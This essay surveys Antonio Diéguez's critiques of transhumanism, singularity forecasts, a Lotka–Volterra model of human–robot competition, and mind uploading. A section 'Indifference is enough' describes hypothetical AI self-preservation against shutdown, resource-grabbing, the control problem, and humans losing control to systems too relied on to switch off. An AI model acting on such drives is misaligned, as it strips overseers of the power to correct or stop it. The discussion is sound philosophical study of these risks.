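# Antonio Diéguez on transhumanism and superintelligence

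## Antonio Diéguez and the claims he examines

Antonio Diéguez Lucena is a Spanish philosopher of science who holds the chair of logic and philosophy of science at the University of Málaga. Since 2001 he has written about transhumanism, the movement that seeks to use technology to take humans beyond their present physical, mental and moral limits, and about the forecasts of intelligent machines that often accompany it. He rejects much of what transhumanists promise but, unlike critics who oppose the whole enterprise, thinks that some ways of improving healthy people may turn out to be feasible and right.

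### From scientific realism to transhumanism

Diéguez began teaching at Málaga in 1984, took his doctorate there in 1987 and became a full professor in 2010. His first major subject was scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories give a roughly true account of a world that exists independently of us. He wrote a book on it, *Realismo científico* (1998), and some twenty articles and chapters. In *Curriculum Vitae Abreviado (CVA)*, Diéguez Lucena (2025) calls his version moderate and places it near those of the philosophers Ilkka Niiniluoto and Philip Kitcher. He also worked on the philosophy of technology, mostly on technological determinism, the thesis that whatever is technically possible will happen regardless of what people want.

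Diéguez came to biology partly through formal study, taking 139 credits of Málaga's biology degree. Philosophers had nearly always tested the arguments for and against realism on physics, and he wanted to test them on biology. He also asked whether the evolution of cognition in animals supports realism. This work led to two books, *La evolución del conocimiento* (2011) and an introduction to the philosophy of biology, *La vida bajo escrutinio* (2012). By 2013 he was publishing on synthetic biology, the design of organisms with new functions, and on how it affects the concept of life. The redesign of human beings is a closely related topic. Moreno Varilla (2019), reviewing the book *Transhumanismo*, sees it as bringing together Diéguez's work on technology and his work on biology.

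Diéguez's first article on the subject, *Milenarismo tecnológico* (2001), appeared ten years before the earlier of the two biology books, and in it he already used a standard model from ecology to test a prediction about robots. He argues against the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who expected intelligent machines to inherit the Earth. The title, which means "technological millenarianism", is his name for the belief that technology will soon end the human era and bring a new one.

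In his 2014 article *La acción tecnológica desde la perspectiva orteguiana*, Diéguez seeks a reply to transhumanism that does not rely on a fixed human essence. He looks for it in *Meditación de la técnica*, a study of what technology is for, which the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in the 1930s. Echeverría (2021) treats the article as a forerunner of the later book and notes that Diéguez co-edited a new edition of Ortega's text in 2015. Diéguez's 2016 essay *La singularidad tecnológica y el desafio posthumano* deals with the claim that self-improving machines are near.

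The main work is the book of 2017. Diéguez (2017), in *Transhumanismo*, proceeds in five parts:

1. He defines the movement, distinguishes its varieties and asks why it attracts so many people.
2. He discusses superintelligent machines, cyborgs and the singularity.
3. He weighs the case for and against biomedical enhancement.
4. He brings in Ortega, under the heading that one has to know what to desire.
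5. He closes by "cooling the promises", among them immortality, and by criticising the trade in promises on which much research funding depends.

In the introduction, Diéguez repeats nearly word for word a judgement he made in 2001, that predictions of a world run by machines are either remote possibilities or plain millenarian fantasies. His view had not changed after sixteen years of further AI research.

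In *La función ideológica del transhumanismo y algunos de sus presupuestos* (2020), an article in the journal *Isegoría*, Diéguez asks what role transhumanist talk plays in present-day politics and which philosophical assumptions it rests on. The book *Cuerpos inadecuados* ("Inadequate bodies") appeared in 2021. Its title alludes to the conviction that human beings live in unfit bodies that technology could perfect. The review *Transhumanismo tecnocientífico, ¿un nuevo metarrelato?* (2023) presents the book as a continuation of the 2017 one, with more proposals and less exposition. A chapter on the governance of AI, *Gobernanza y control institucional para el futuro de la inteligencia artificial*, dates from about the same time, and its references run up to 2021. *Pensar la tecnología* (2024) is a philosophical guide to current technological development. The latest piece is *El apocalipsis*,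 an essay in the February 2026 issue of the magazine *Letras Libres*, in which Diéguez (2026) examines the end-of-the-world talk coming out of Silicon Valley.

### Two routes to the posthuman

Diéguez's definitions of transhumanism differ in wording but hardly in content. In a conference paper, *Transhumanismo y naturaleza humana*, he describes it as the search for physical, mental or moral human enhancement through technology, chiefly biotechnology, robotics and AI. Human enhancement here means using drugs, gene editing or devices to improve healthy people rather than to cure disease. In its most radical form, the movement works towards the posthuman, a being descended from humans or made by them that no longer belongs to the human species. In one of the movement's founding texts, from 1990, the philosopher Max More already defined transhumanism as a family of philosophies that seek to guide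 us to a posthuman condition. He wrote that they share humanism's respect for reason and science but expect radical changes in human nature.

Gutierro Carrasco (2018), in *Transhumanismo. La búsqueda tecnológica del mejoramiento humano*, reports that Diéguez's 2017 book distinguishes cultural from technoscientific transhumanism and divides the second into an AI branch and a biomedical branch. In the *Isegoría* article, Diéguez sets the cultural current aside, naming the philosopher Rosi Braidotti as its representative, and treats technoscientific posthumanism as simply the extreme form of transhumanism.

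The first route is biomedical. It begins with medicines that raise a person's capacities and, in its ambitious form, leads to editing the germline, the genetic material that parents pass to their descendants. In an interview with Catalán (2025), *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables*, Diéguez says this would produce a posthuman once the altered people could have children with one another but no longer with the rest of us. This is the ordinary biological test for a separate species. He adds that no safe technique for it exists yet.

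The second route uses machines. People might fuse with devices and become cyborgs, organisms in which the artificial and the organic are closely connected. Diéguez uses the word strictly, excluding teenagers who are always on their phones and patients with pacemakers or cochlear implants. People might instead try mind uploading, the supposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a machine. He told Catalán that supporters of this route would count the result as a new species less because it was biologically separate from us than because it had an intelligence orders of magnitude above ours, a far longer life and much greater strength.

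So the word "posthuman" covers two rather different things, and what a critic has to show depends on which is meant. Claims about the first kind depend on genetics and reproductive biology, while claims about the second depend on whether machines can have minds and whether a person's mind could survive the move into one. In the *Isegoría* article, Diéguez finds that many transhumanists put the two routes in sequence, with biotechnology improving the body first and machines replacing it afterwards. He does not think the two equally credible. In the introduction to *Transhumanismo*, he calls the arguments for biomedical enhancement well constructed and gives most of his attention to changes that would leave people recognisably human, which would have to come first in any case and are the closest to being feasible.

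In the 2026 essay, Diéguez takes up the philosopher Émile Torres's observation that some people who plan for a posthuman future deny that they foresee the end of humanity. They can deny this because they use the word "humanity" in a misleading way, to include posthumans even though posthumans would belong to another species.

### General intelligence, superintelligence, singularity

Three terms from AI recur in this debate, and popular accounts often confuse them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can solve problems across many fields, as humans do, rather than only in one. In the governance chapter, Diéguez writes that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, "apparently" coined the term around 2007. The first book devoted to AGI came out that year. Its editors, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, also required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control,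 and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know when it was made. Diéguez finds the same aim much earlier, in the General Problem Solver, a program that Herbert Simon, J. C. Shaw and Allen Newell built in 1957.

Superintelligence is an AI far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. The singularity is the supposed moment when machines begin to improve themselves in a runaway process that leaves human intelligence behind. Authors define the singularity so differently that, as Diéguez remarks in the 2016 essay, nobody is sure what it is, though everybody seems to know that it is close.

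Diéguez traces the idea through four authors. In 1965 the mathematician Irving J. Good foresaw an "explosion" of machine intelligence and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, called this explosion the "singularity" and said it would end the human era. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence in 2029 and that the singularity would come around 2045. He expected this to turn out well, with people merging with the machines. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014), without using the term "singularity", that such a machine may come fairly soon and that humans would have great trouble controlling it. How to keep an autonomous and very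 capable AI from harming people is now called the control problem.

Kurzweil's version ties these terms to the second route. Diéguez points out that it contains two proposals, that people will build an artificial superintelligence and that they will raise their own intelligence to posthuman levels, largely by joining with machines. Either could happen without the other. Someone could also expect AGI and still doubt the singularity, since a machine might reach the breadth of human intelligence and then improve slowly, or only as fast as its builders allow.

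### A debate held at the extremes

In the *Isegoría* article, Diéguez thinks people mostly take extreme positions on whether any of this is plausible or desirable. Some reject it totally, while others accept it, either with resignation, like the historian Yuval Noah Harari, or with enthusiasm, like More, Bostrom and Kurzweil. He also makes the stronger claim that one sector of transhumanism seeks this polarisation because it is useful.

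Presenting the debate as a clash over the future of the species is useful first because it attracts publicity, while few people outside the field will follow a dispute over nuances, procedures or priorities. Some transhumanists also call themselves "proactive" or "technoprogressive" and call their opponents "bioconservatives", people who want human beings to stay as they are. Diéguez describes this second label as a ragbag. It covers the religious right and those who fear for the foundations of morality, but also ecosocialists and deep ecologists, who see transhumanism as an extreme form of capitalism. These labels make someone who objects to a particular technology, or to the way a company sells it, look like an enemy of improvement in general.

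This explains convincingly how the labels work, but it is weaker as an account of motive. Diéguez cites no transhumanist who recommends the tactic, and he concedes that a movement that announces the end of the human species with pleasure would draw fierce condemnation without any plan. He told Catalán that the same person sometimes occupies both extremes, citing Bostrom for near-certain doom in *Superintelligence* and something like paradise in *Deep Utopia* (2024). But the two positions are consistent, because Bostrom makes the first outcome conditional on a superintelligence that escapes control and the second on one that shares human values. The two books do illustrate how little room the discussion leaves for a future only somewhat different from the present.

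Diéguez calls the choice between transhumanism and bioconservatism a false dichotomy and considers total permission and total prohibition equally undesirable. In the *Isegoría* article, he argues that someone can push for technology that relieves old human miseries without wanting every technology permitted, and can condemn technology that serves only profit or an elite while still recognizing what it might improve.

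People who want to prohibit changes to the human genome usually argue that such changes damage human dignity. Diéguez replies that "dignity" is a vague concept, and that editing genes to cure or prevent disease may well promote a person's dignity, as long as it does not turn that person into an instrument and leaves them better able to run their own life. The most enthusiastic transhumanists would let parents' wishes alone decide their children's traits, in a genetic market with few or no rules. Diéguez says neither the public nor scientists support this, and cites the reaction when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui brought about the birth of twin girls with edited genes. The criticism was almost unanimous, though it was more about the haste and lack of safety than the idea of the modification itself. Two prominent appeals followed, both for a moratorium rather than a permanent ban.

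Diéguez can also point to respected bodies that take a middle position. In 2017 a report of the US National Academies accepted trials of heritable gene editing under strict conditions and for treatment only. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body, went further in 2018 and did not rule out enhancement. In 2019 the German Ethics Council unanimously rejected the view that the germline is inviolable in principle. None of the three rules out heritable editing in principle, but they disagree about where permission should stop. Diéguez writes that lawmakers and philosophers still have to settle where the limits lie, how broad a consensus would make a heritable change legitimate, and whether anyone should ever carry such changes as far as a new species.

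Diéguez argues in *Transhumanismo* that sensible regulation will work better than prohibition, and he told Catalán that the criteria should be clear, widely agreed and open to revision, since nobody can know the moral ideals of future generations. He also wants to keep the discussion of gene editing separate from the media argument over immortality and cyborgs, because many people who defend some enhancement do not consider themselves transhumanists. He still credits the movement with forcing a debate that was due anyway, and agrees with it that no unchanging human essence stands in the way. Even Marcos (2018), who wrote a full-length reply to the 2017 book in *Bases filosóficas para una crítica al transhumanismo*, calls the book's account of the movement informed and fair on both the biological and computational sides.

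Diéguez's moderation about enhancement does not extend to all his views on machines. In the 2016 essay, he argued that an autonomous superintelligence, if possible, is unlikely to be good for human beings. In that case, he wrote, researchers should keep to systems built for specific tasks and give up on general AI forever.

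## Whether superintelligence will come and displace humans

Forecasts of a future run by machines combine three separate claims: that superintelligence is possible, that it is coming soon, and that it would displace human beings. Diéguez has never called superintelligence impossible, and he thinks nobody can say when it might arrive. His statements on displacement are hard to reconcile. In 2001 he thought intelligent robots, even if they existed, were very unlikely to wipe out humanity, but in 2016 he thought a superintelligence could destroy people through indifference alone.

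### Moore's law and the date of the singularity

Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level in 2029, as measured by the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He expects the singularity to follow after about fifteen years of self-improvement by AI. His confidence in these dates comes largely from Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals, which Diéguez puts at eighteen months to two years. Kurzweil extends this to information technology in general and calls the result the law of accelerating returns.

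Diéguez replies that Moore's law is a contingent regularity. It has held so far, but no physical cause guarantees that it will continue. Moore proposed it as a target for the microelectronics industry. All known exponential growth eventually levels off, and by 2016 there were signs of this in chips. Processor speeds had stalled since 2004 because faster chips overheated, and in February 2016 the journal *Nature* reported that the industry was about to acknowledge that the law was nearing its end. Moore thought the singularity would never happen.

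Kurzweil accepts that any single technology reaches a plateau, but he expects a new one to take over each time, as transistors once replaced vacuum tubes. In 2016 the quantum computer was the favourite candidate. By then, researchers had made only twelve of its basic units work together, for a fraction of a microsecond, so Diéguez thought it too early to judge. He also argues that a series of such replacements must end at some point. The important question is whether growth will stop before or after machines become able and willing to take control. Kurzweil asserts that it will stop afterwards, but Diéguez finds no argument for this beyond Kurzweil's trust in his own law.

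The possibility of a plateau is a good reply to someone who predicts a date for superintelligence, but it doesn't justify a later date, because the plateau could just as well lie far above human intelligence.

Diéguez also denies that more computing power amounts to more intelligence. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but useless for anything else, and he takes much the same view of the AI successes of the time, such as IBM's quiz-winning Watson and the Go program AlphaGo. He adds that an intelligent being probably faces some problems that no algorithm can solve, but he does not say which. His account of deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, is less convincing. He describes it as resting on Bayes's theorem, more computing power and masses of data, with no great theoretical advance behind it. Bayes's theorem is a rule for updating probabilities,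 but most such networks learn by repeatedly adjusting their internal weights to reduce their errors.

Diéguez had two further reasons for caution. The first was the record of earlier forecasts, which he had reviewed in 2001. The astronomer Robert Jastrow expected computers to match human intelligence by 1995. Moravec compared the best robots to insects in the mid-1980s and again in 2000, yet still expected robots to overtake people before 2050. The second reason was how little specialists said on the subject. In 2006 *AI Magazine* asked twenty-five leading researchers about the next twenty-five years of their field, and Diéguez notes that none of them mentioned superintelligence or a singularity. Few discussed robots with human-level intelligence, and nearly all who did said that such robots were still a long way off.

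### Possible, but perhaps never built

Diéguez concedes that nobody has shown superintelligence to be impossible, which would require a proof by reasoning alone. He insists only that its being possible does not mean it is coming, since the difficulties might be too great for people ever to overcome. He ends the 2016 essay by citing the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who held that true AI was logically possible but utterly implausible because we had no idea how to begin building it.

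*Inteligencia artificial, superinteligencia y mejora cognitiva* (Duarte Arias, 2026) refers readers to Diéguez for a detailed analysis of Moore's law, then turns to the best-known philosophical case for superintelligence, which does not use that law. The philosopher David Chalmers gives two reasons for expecting machines as intelligent as people. If the brain is a kind of machine, another machine could reproduce what it does. And if blind evolution produced intelligence, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. The next step comes from Irving J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones.

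Diéguez's objections to Kurzweil do not refute this argument. He can still use against it his distinction between what is possible and what people will manage to build, though this works better against a predicted date than against the eventual outcome. Duarte Arias goes further, using well-known objections by John Searle, Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus to deny that AI can reach a superhuman stage, but accepts that it extends particular human abilities beyond their ordinary limits.

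The Spanish philosopher Fernando Broncano also gives a firmer no. In *Las entrañas de la inteligencia artificial y lo entrañable de su uso*, Broncano (2025) distinguishes three degrees of generality. At the lowest, a system can freely recombine its concepts, so if it can think "John is happy" and "Harry is sad", it can also think "John is sad". He leaves open whether language models can do this, though they appear to. The middle degree joins concepts to skills, emotions and the workings of a living body. At the highest, a subject can judge its own chances of success and has its own order of values. Broncano says there would be no singularity without that last degree, even if a machine had absorbed all human knowledge and solved problems beyond any human brain. He bases his answer on what the machine would be, but someone worried about displacement needs to know what it could do, and the machine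 he describes would already be formidable.

In the 2021 chapter on governance, Diéguez chooses that second approach. He is less concerned with whether machines really think or understand than with how they will act and what power people will give them. He does not take a categorical position on whether superintelligence is feasible. He says that computers lack common sense, which he explains as the ability to understand situations as the context changes. But he also cites the psychologist Linda Gottfredson's definition of intelligence, which includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. He says that machines already do everything in this definition, with the possible exceptions of thinking abstractly and grasping complex ideas, and he does not rule out in advance that they could do those too.

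Diéguez sounds more doubtful in February 2026, when he asks whether a general AI, meaning one that understands the world at least as well as a human does, is "even feasible". He also makes fun of the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at one in ten. Diéguez complains that such forecasters are too sure of what nobody knows. But in 2021 he had argued that we need not settle whether machines understand anything before worrying about them. The danger he described then would therefore largely remain even if general AI in this sense is not feasible.

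By September, Diéguez (2026) had shifted his emphasis again, arguing in *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles* that the real danger is the elite that controls AI rather than AI itself. Floridi also remains unconvinced. In *Luciano Floridi*, Fontevecchia (2026) reports his view that AI is a form of agency that acts and produces effects without understanding anything.

### The premises in late 2026

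Diéguez's view of whether superintelligence is feasible has changed little in ten years, while the technology has changed enormously. In 2016 he could truthfully write that no AI had general abilities, and in 2021 he still described every success as narrow. That description is no longer accurate, because single models now converse, translate, write software and prove theorems. Even Broncano, who rejects the singularity, writes of general-purpose AI.

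Mathematics gives the clearest evidence, because computers can check the proofs. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely an efficient algorithm can approach the best solution to many optimisation problems. The proof comes with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Aaronson describes two further results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, also with versions for Lean. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture had been open since the late 1970s. On the same day, three researchers published a fast algorithm for finding the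 cheapest way to connect a network and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

Such work makes it hard to keep counting abstract thought as a possible exception. The results are also evidence against Diéguez's 2001 suggestion that people might keep the creative and imaginative work while robots took over repetitive tasks and data processing. The twenty-five years that *AI Magazine* asked about do not end until 2031, so the specialists' silence was a poor guide to their own field.

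The premise about computing power has held up better, but it does not help the sceptic. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates had typically been too high. So Diéguez was right that computing power alone does not explain intelligence, and Kurzweil put too much weight on hardware. But if better methods drive progress, the end of Moore's law need not stop it. Finding better methods is also intellectual work, which is the activity Good's argument depends on.

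This process won't necessarily keep accelerating. Improvements in algorithms may level off too, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage of chips could slow progress even for very clever machines. Diéguez's point about plateaus is therefore still a reason for uncertainty.

His complaint about common sense is harder to assess. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google put 544 questions that people find easy to eighteen models. They built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 per cent when they had to answer correctly on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. A machine that makes such mistakes on easy questions is not yet a superintelligence. Still, Kelly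 and colleagues trace 73 per cent of the wrong answers to visual perception, which suggests that the remaining errors come mostly from trouble with seeing rather than with understanding a changing situation.

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI therefore looks far less fanciful than it did in 2016, but Moore's law supports his date for the singularity no better than it did then.

### What robots would need in order to replace people

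In the 2001 article, Diéguez grants for the sake of argument that machines more intelligent than humans will exist, and asks whether humans will go extinct as a result. Moravec thought they probably would, because intelligent machines would be "alternative inhabitants" of our ecological niche, the place and resources a species depends on, and would threaten us even if they meant well. To avoid this, he proposed moving human minds into machines.

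Diéguez first doubts that the robots would be versatile enough for the question to arise, since he expected the market to prefer specialised ones. The commercial success of general-purpose models has overtaken that guess, at least for software. He then sets out three conditions that robots would have to meet:

1. They must be able to preserve and reproduce themselves, and must also want to. He does not think it obvious that a machine would develop such a desire merely by being intelligent.
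2. They must be able to live without people. They would have to find their own energy and set their own goals, which in his view takes some picture of themselves and so a degree of self-consciousness.
3. They must use largely the same resources as people. Species with different needs, or with similar needs that they satisfy differently, have no reason to compete for a niche.

Moravec takes the first two conditions for granted and, as Diéguez observes, never discusses the third. Moravec also pictures humanity as a proud parent handing over the business to its "mind children", which is hard to reconcile with competition for survival. Diéguez says that if all three conditions held, a war like the one in the film *Terminator* would be more likely than such a handover.

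### The competition model

Even real competition need not end in extinction. Diéguez shows this with the Lotka–Volterra model, which ecologists use for two species that compete for resources. Let N₁ be the number of humans and N₂ the number of robots. K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the numbers that the environment would support if the other species were absent. The coefficient a₁₂ measures how much one extra robot holds back the human population, compared with one extra human, and a₂₁ measures the effect of a human on the robots. With r₁ and r₂ as the growth rates, the standard equations are:

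dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − a₁₂N₂)/K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(K₂ − N₂ − a₂₁N₁)/K₂

Four outcomes are possible: the humans win, the robots win, both survive, or the winner depends on how many of each there are at the start. The robots eliminate the humans whatever the starting numbers if a₁₂ is greater than K₁/K₂ and a₂₁ is less than K₂/K₁. The first inequality means that a full population of robots leaves no room for the human population to grow, and the second means that a full population of humans still leaves room for the robot population to grow.

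Some invented numbers show how much depends on the coefficients. Suppose the Earth could support 10 billion humans or 20 billion robots, and a₂₁ is 0.5, well below K₂/K₁ = 2. The threshold for a₁₂ is then 10/20, or 0.5. If a₁₂ is 0.8, humans die out. If it is 0.3, both species survive, but the human population settles at (10 − 0.3 × 20)/(1 − 0.3 × 0.5), or about 4.7 billion, less than half its original size. If it is 0.49, the two species still coexist, but only some 265 million humans remain, which would be a catastrophe.

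Diéguez grants that the robots would easily win if they were much better competitors and the environment could support many more of them. He argues that nobody knows the coefficients, so all four outcomes remain possible. That is a fair answer to Moravec's confidence, but it does not support Diéguez's own description of the danger as very remote, because someone who cannot estimate the coefficients cannot call any of the outcomes improbable. He adds that the two species coexist in most cases of competition that ecologists observe. However, ecologists can only observe competitors that have not yet eliminated each other, so the sample is biased towards coexistence.

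He also states that growth rates are irrelevant to all four outcomes. They don't affect which of the four cases applies, but they can decide who wins when the winner depends on the starting numbers. Suppose a₁₂ stays at 0.8, a₂₁ rises to 3, and there are initially 3 billion humans and 3 billion robots. If the robots multiply much faster, they reach about 11 billion before the human population has changed much, and the humans then die out. If the humans multiply much faster, the robots die out. Machines that can build copies of themselves in a factory might well have the advantage here.

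A further argument concerns the third condition. The more two species differ, the less their needs usually overlap, and Moravec imagined machines 10³⁰ times as intelligent as people. Diéguez infers that such machines would hardly want our niche. Oxygen and water vapour would corrode them, and solar energy is easier to get in space, so they might leave the Earth to us as a farmer who moves to the city leaves the barn to the mice. Moravec considered this possibility too. Yet great differences do not always protect the weaker side, since humans have little in common with forest beetles but still clear forests for farmland. Machines could likewise take land, metals and energy that people need, even for very different purposes.

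### Indifference is enough

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), later developed by Bostrom in *Superintelligence*, that counts against the first condition, a desire to survive and reproduce. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot achieve the goal once someone has switched it off. Energy, materials and extra copies of itself would also help with most goals. The machine would then protect itself and gather resources as part of its planning, without any feelings or self-consciousness, and would come into conflict with people over resources that both can use.

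The objection applies only to a machine that pursues lasting goals and plans far ahead. Diéguez had already suggested in 2001 that machines might surpass people in everything, and even have preferences, without controlling their own destiny. His second condition also still matters to some extent, because a machine that depends on people to run its power stations has a reason to keep them alive until it can do without them.

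By 2016, however, Diéguez had accepted the core of the argument. He uses Bostrom's example of a machine that makes as many paper clips as possible, regardless of the consequences, and concludes that its indifference, "not its malevolence", would destroy us. He does not return to the three conditions of 2001, although this conclusion makes them much less reassuring.

Diéguez considers *Superintelligence* more realistic than Kurzweil's book, and credits Bostrom with honesty for presenting superintelligence as an existential risk and for not offering mind uploading as an escape. He concludes from it that none of the controls Bostrom examines would really work unless the machine had somehow made respect for human interests its own, and he regards the pages on how to bring this about as, in practice, an admission of failure. He thinks it would be asking a great deal to expect a superintelligence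 to arrive at an ethics like ours, since it would have a different kind of body, a different history, no upbringing among people and perhaps no emotions.

Diéguez is less fair to Bostrom on timing. He says that Bostrom, like Kurzweil, is convinced that superintelligence will arrive soon and suddenly, and that both rely more on visions of the future than on data. Bostrom did think a rapid take-off more likely than a slow one, but he gave human-level machines a sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century and allowed that they might come much later. Neither Bostrom's warning nor Diéguez's own conclusion about indifference depends on when superintelligence arrives.

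In the 2021 chapter, Diéguez describes how people could lose control without any competition or hostility. They might come to depend so completely on systems that decide for them that switching the systems off would be unthinkable, even when the decisions went against what people wanted.

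## Mind uploading, the body and human enhancement

Moravec proposed that people could keep up with intelligent machines by becoming machines themselves, and Diéguez describes his suggested procedures in the 2001 article. Engineers might program a machine, step by step, to simulate every neuron in a brain. A computer might accompany someone through life, learn to imitate everything they do and take their place when they die. Or a computer in the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, might gradually take over the brain's functions as the person aged. Moravec believed that people with copies would not die until the last copy perished, because he considered a faithful copy exactly as good as the original.

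Diéguez grants the technology for the sake of argument. His objection is that the person who hoped to survive would still die.

### Why a copy is not the original

Uploading owes much of its appeal to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what it does, not because of what it is made of. If silicon chips could take on every functional state of a brain, they would have the same mental processes, such as remembering a face or seeing a colour. Diéguez argues that even a consistent functionalist cannot get immortality out of this:

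1. A brain and a machine in the same functional state have the same type of mental state.
2. Each particular mental state needs a particular physical system, because it consists in that system's being in that functional state.
3. A brain and a machine are two systems, so they have two mental states of the same type, not one state that they share.
4. A perfect copy of me would therefore remember what I remember and judge as I judge, but it would not be me.

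Similarly, two printed copies of a novel contain the same words, but burning one still destroys that copy.

Diéguez illustrates the point with a story by the philosophers Andrew Brook and Robert Stainton. A customer visits the Center for Eternal Life to have their mind moved into a rejuvenated body. They lie down, hear some buzzing and get up again. An attendant explains that the machine built the new body and loaded the customer's mind into it, but the power failed before it could destroy the old body. The attendant asks the customer to lie down again. Diéguez doubts that anyone would agree, even Moravec or Minsky. But only the timing differs from the original plan, so if lying down the second time means death, it would have meant death the first time too.

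Moravec answers that such fears come from a mistaken theory, "body identity", which defines a person by the material of their body. He prefers "pattern identity", which defines a person as the pattern and process going on in the body and brain. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote, dismissing the rest as jelly. He points out that the body replaces all its atoms over the years while the person stays the same.

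Diéguez replies that ageing changes a body without replacing it, and that people experience these changes as happening to their own body. The body may therefore still be part of who someone is, even though its atoms are replaced. He concedes that having the same body is not enough to remain the same person, since a severe mental disorder may change someone's identity. He also objects that if pattern identity were true, a mathematical function that models a physical system would be identical to that system. This objection is weaker, because Moravec means a running process, not a description of one.

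Moravec concludes that the mind can be separated from the body, and he calls this view dualist. Diéguez agrees that it is, because a dualist can allow one mind to be in two material systems at once, whereas a functionalist cannot. Moravec's dualism is unusual because it replaces Descartes's soul with a pattern. But a person, unlike a pattern such as a melody, cannot exist in several places at once. Suppose two copies, A and B, are both identical to the original. Then A must be identical to B, which is false as soon as one is in Málaga and the other in Pittsburgh. Diéguez makes a similar point using Kant's argument against Leibniz that two things in different places cannot be the same thing, however alike they are. This argument refutes Moravec's claim about copies, whether or not he is a dualist.

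### Gradual replacement and Parfit's challenge

The argument depends on there being two systems, which some kinds of uploading never produce. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing one per cent of a brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After a hundred months the whole brain is artificial, and no old body is left over. It is hard to believe that any single operation kills the patient, and if the same person survives each one, the same person is there at the end.

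Moravec's computer in the corpus callosum works in much the same way. Diéguez describes it but does not answer it separately, and his remark about ageing makes it harder for him to answer, because a patient might well experience each new circuit as a change in their own body, just as people experience ageing.

Diéguez could reply in two ways. First, many harmless steps can add up to a great change, so a hundred operations may not be safe together even if each is safe alone. Second, when the body replaces its atoms, a living organism maintains itself, whereas the operations eliminate the living brain. The second reply fits his belief that the body is part of the person, but he would have to defend that belief directly, because counting copies will not establish it.

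The philosopher Derek Parfit raises a different difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he discusses a machine that scans a traveller on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. In one version the traveller survives the scan but will die of heart failure within days. Parfit accepts that the replica is somebody else, but he thinks this matters little, because what we should care about is whether our memories, intentions and character continue, and they do. He concludes that having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival. On this view, the customer's refusal to lie down again is understandable but rests on a mistake about what we lose when we die.

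Diéguez says that even if a copy survives, the person has still ceased to exist. Parfit could agree and still dispute how bad that is. So Diéguez's argument works against Moravec, who promised that people themselves would live on, but not against someone who offers only a successor with the person's memories and plans.

Diéguez's later argument relied more on the role of the body. In *¿Podremos vencer a la muerte?* ("Can we defeat death?"), Diéguez (2019) questions the comparison of the mind to software that can run on any hardware. If the mind depends on the body, as defenders of "embodied" theories hold, a new body would bring a different mind, perhaps so different that the earlier individual would have disappeared. The argument also applies to gradual replacement of the whole body, but its implications are less clear for someone who keeps their body and changes only the material of the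 brain. In 2025 he told Catalán that uploading is science fiction and will remain so. His 2001 argument doesn't support this prediction, because there he assumed that the technology would work.

### Bodies as the wrong support

In *Cuerpos inadecuados*, Diéguez extends this criticism from uploading to the whole transhumanist movement. According to Quer's (2022) *Reseña de Cuerpos inadecuados. El desafío transhumanista a la filosofía*, he defines the movement by its belief that the body is the wrong support for a human being. Echeverría (2021) notes that the book collects recent articles but finds a clear line of argument in it.

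One of its chapters discusses the thirteen assumptions that Diéguez had listed in *Isegoría*. He does not claim that every transhumanist accepts all of them, or that they are all simply false. His own views are closer to some of them than readers might expect of a critic.

The assumptions about life are among the more plausible. Many transhumanists see no sharp boundary between the natural and the artificial or between the living and the non-living. They think of organisms as biological machines whose complexity gives rise to new properties. They infer that an equally complex artificial system could have the same properties, including consciousness, and would then deserve moral consideration. Diéguez presents this view without trying to refute it, and remarks that organs have functions, as artefacts do, although nobody planned the organs.

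Diéguez is much less sympathetic to transhumanists who go on to describe life and mind as information. The geneticist Craig Venter, for instance, treats life as digital code in the genome, which could be sent elsewhere and reconstructed. On this view, the biological body is incidental, and a human life would lose none of its value without it. Diéguez objects that this separates mind from body in a way that conflicts with much of current science and philosophy. This is indeed a large step, since someone can believe that a silicon machine might be conscious without believing that any particular human mind could move into one.

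This goes along with contempt for the body as a source of weakness, disease and death. Diéguez regards this as a secular version of Gnosticism, an ancient religious movement that saw the body as a prison for the spirit. In 2001 he wrote that Moravec and Minsky were more ascetic than the old moralists, who at least recognised the power of sensuality when they condemned it.

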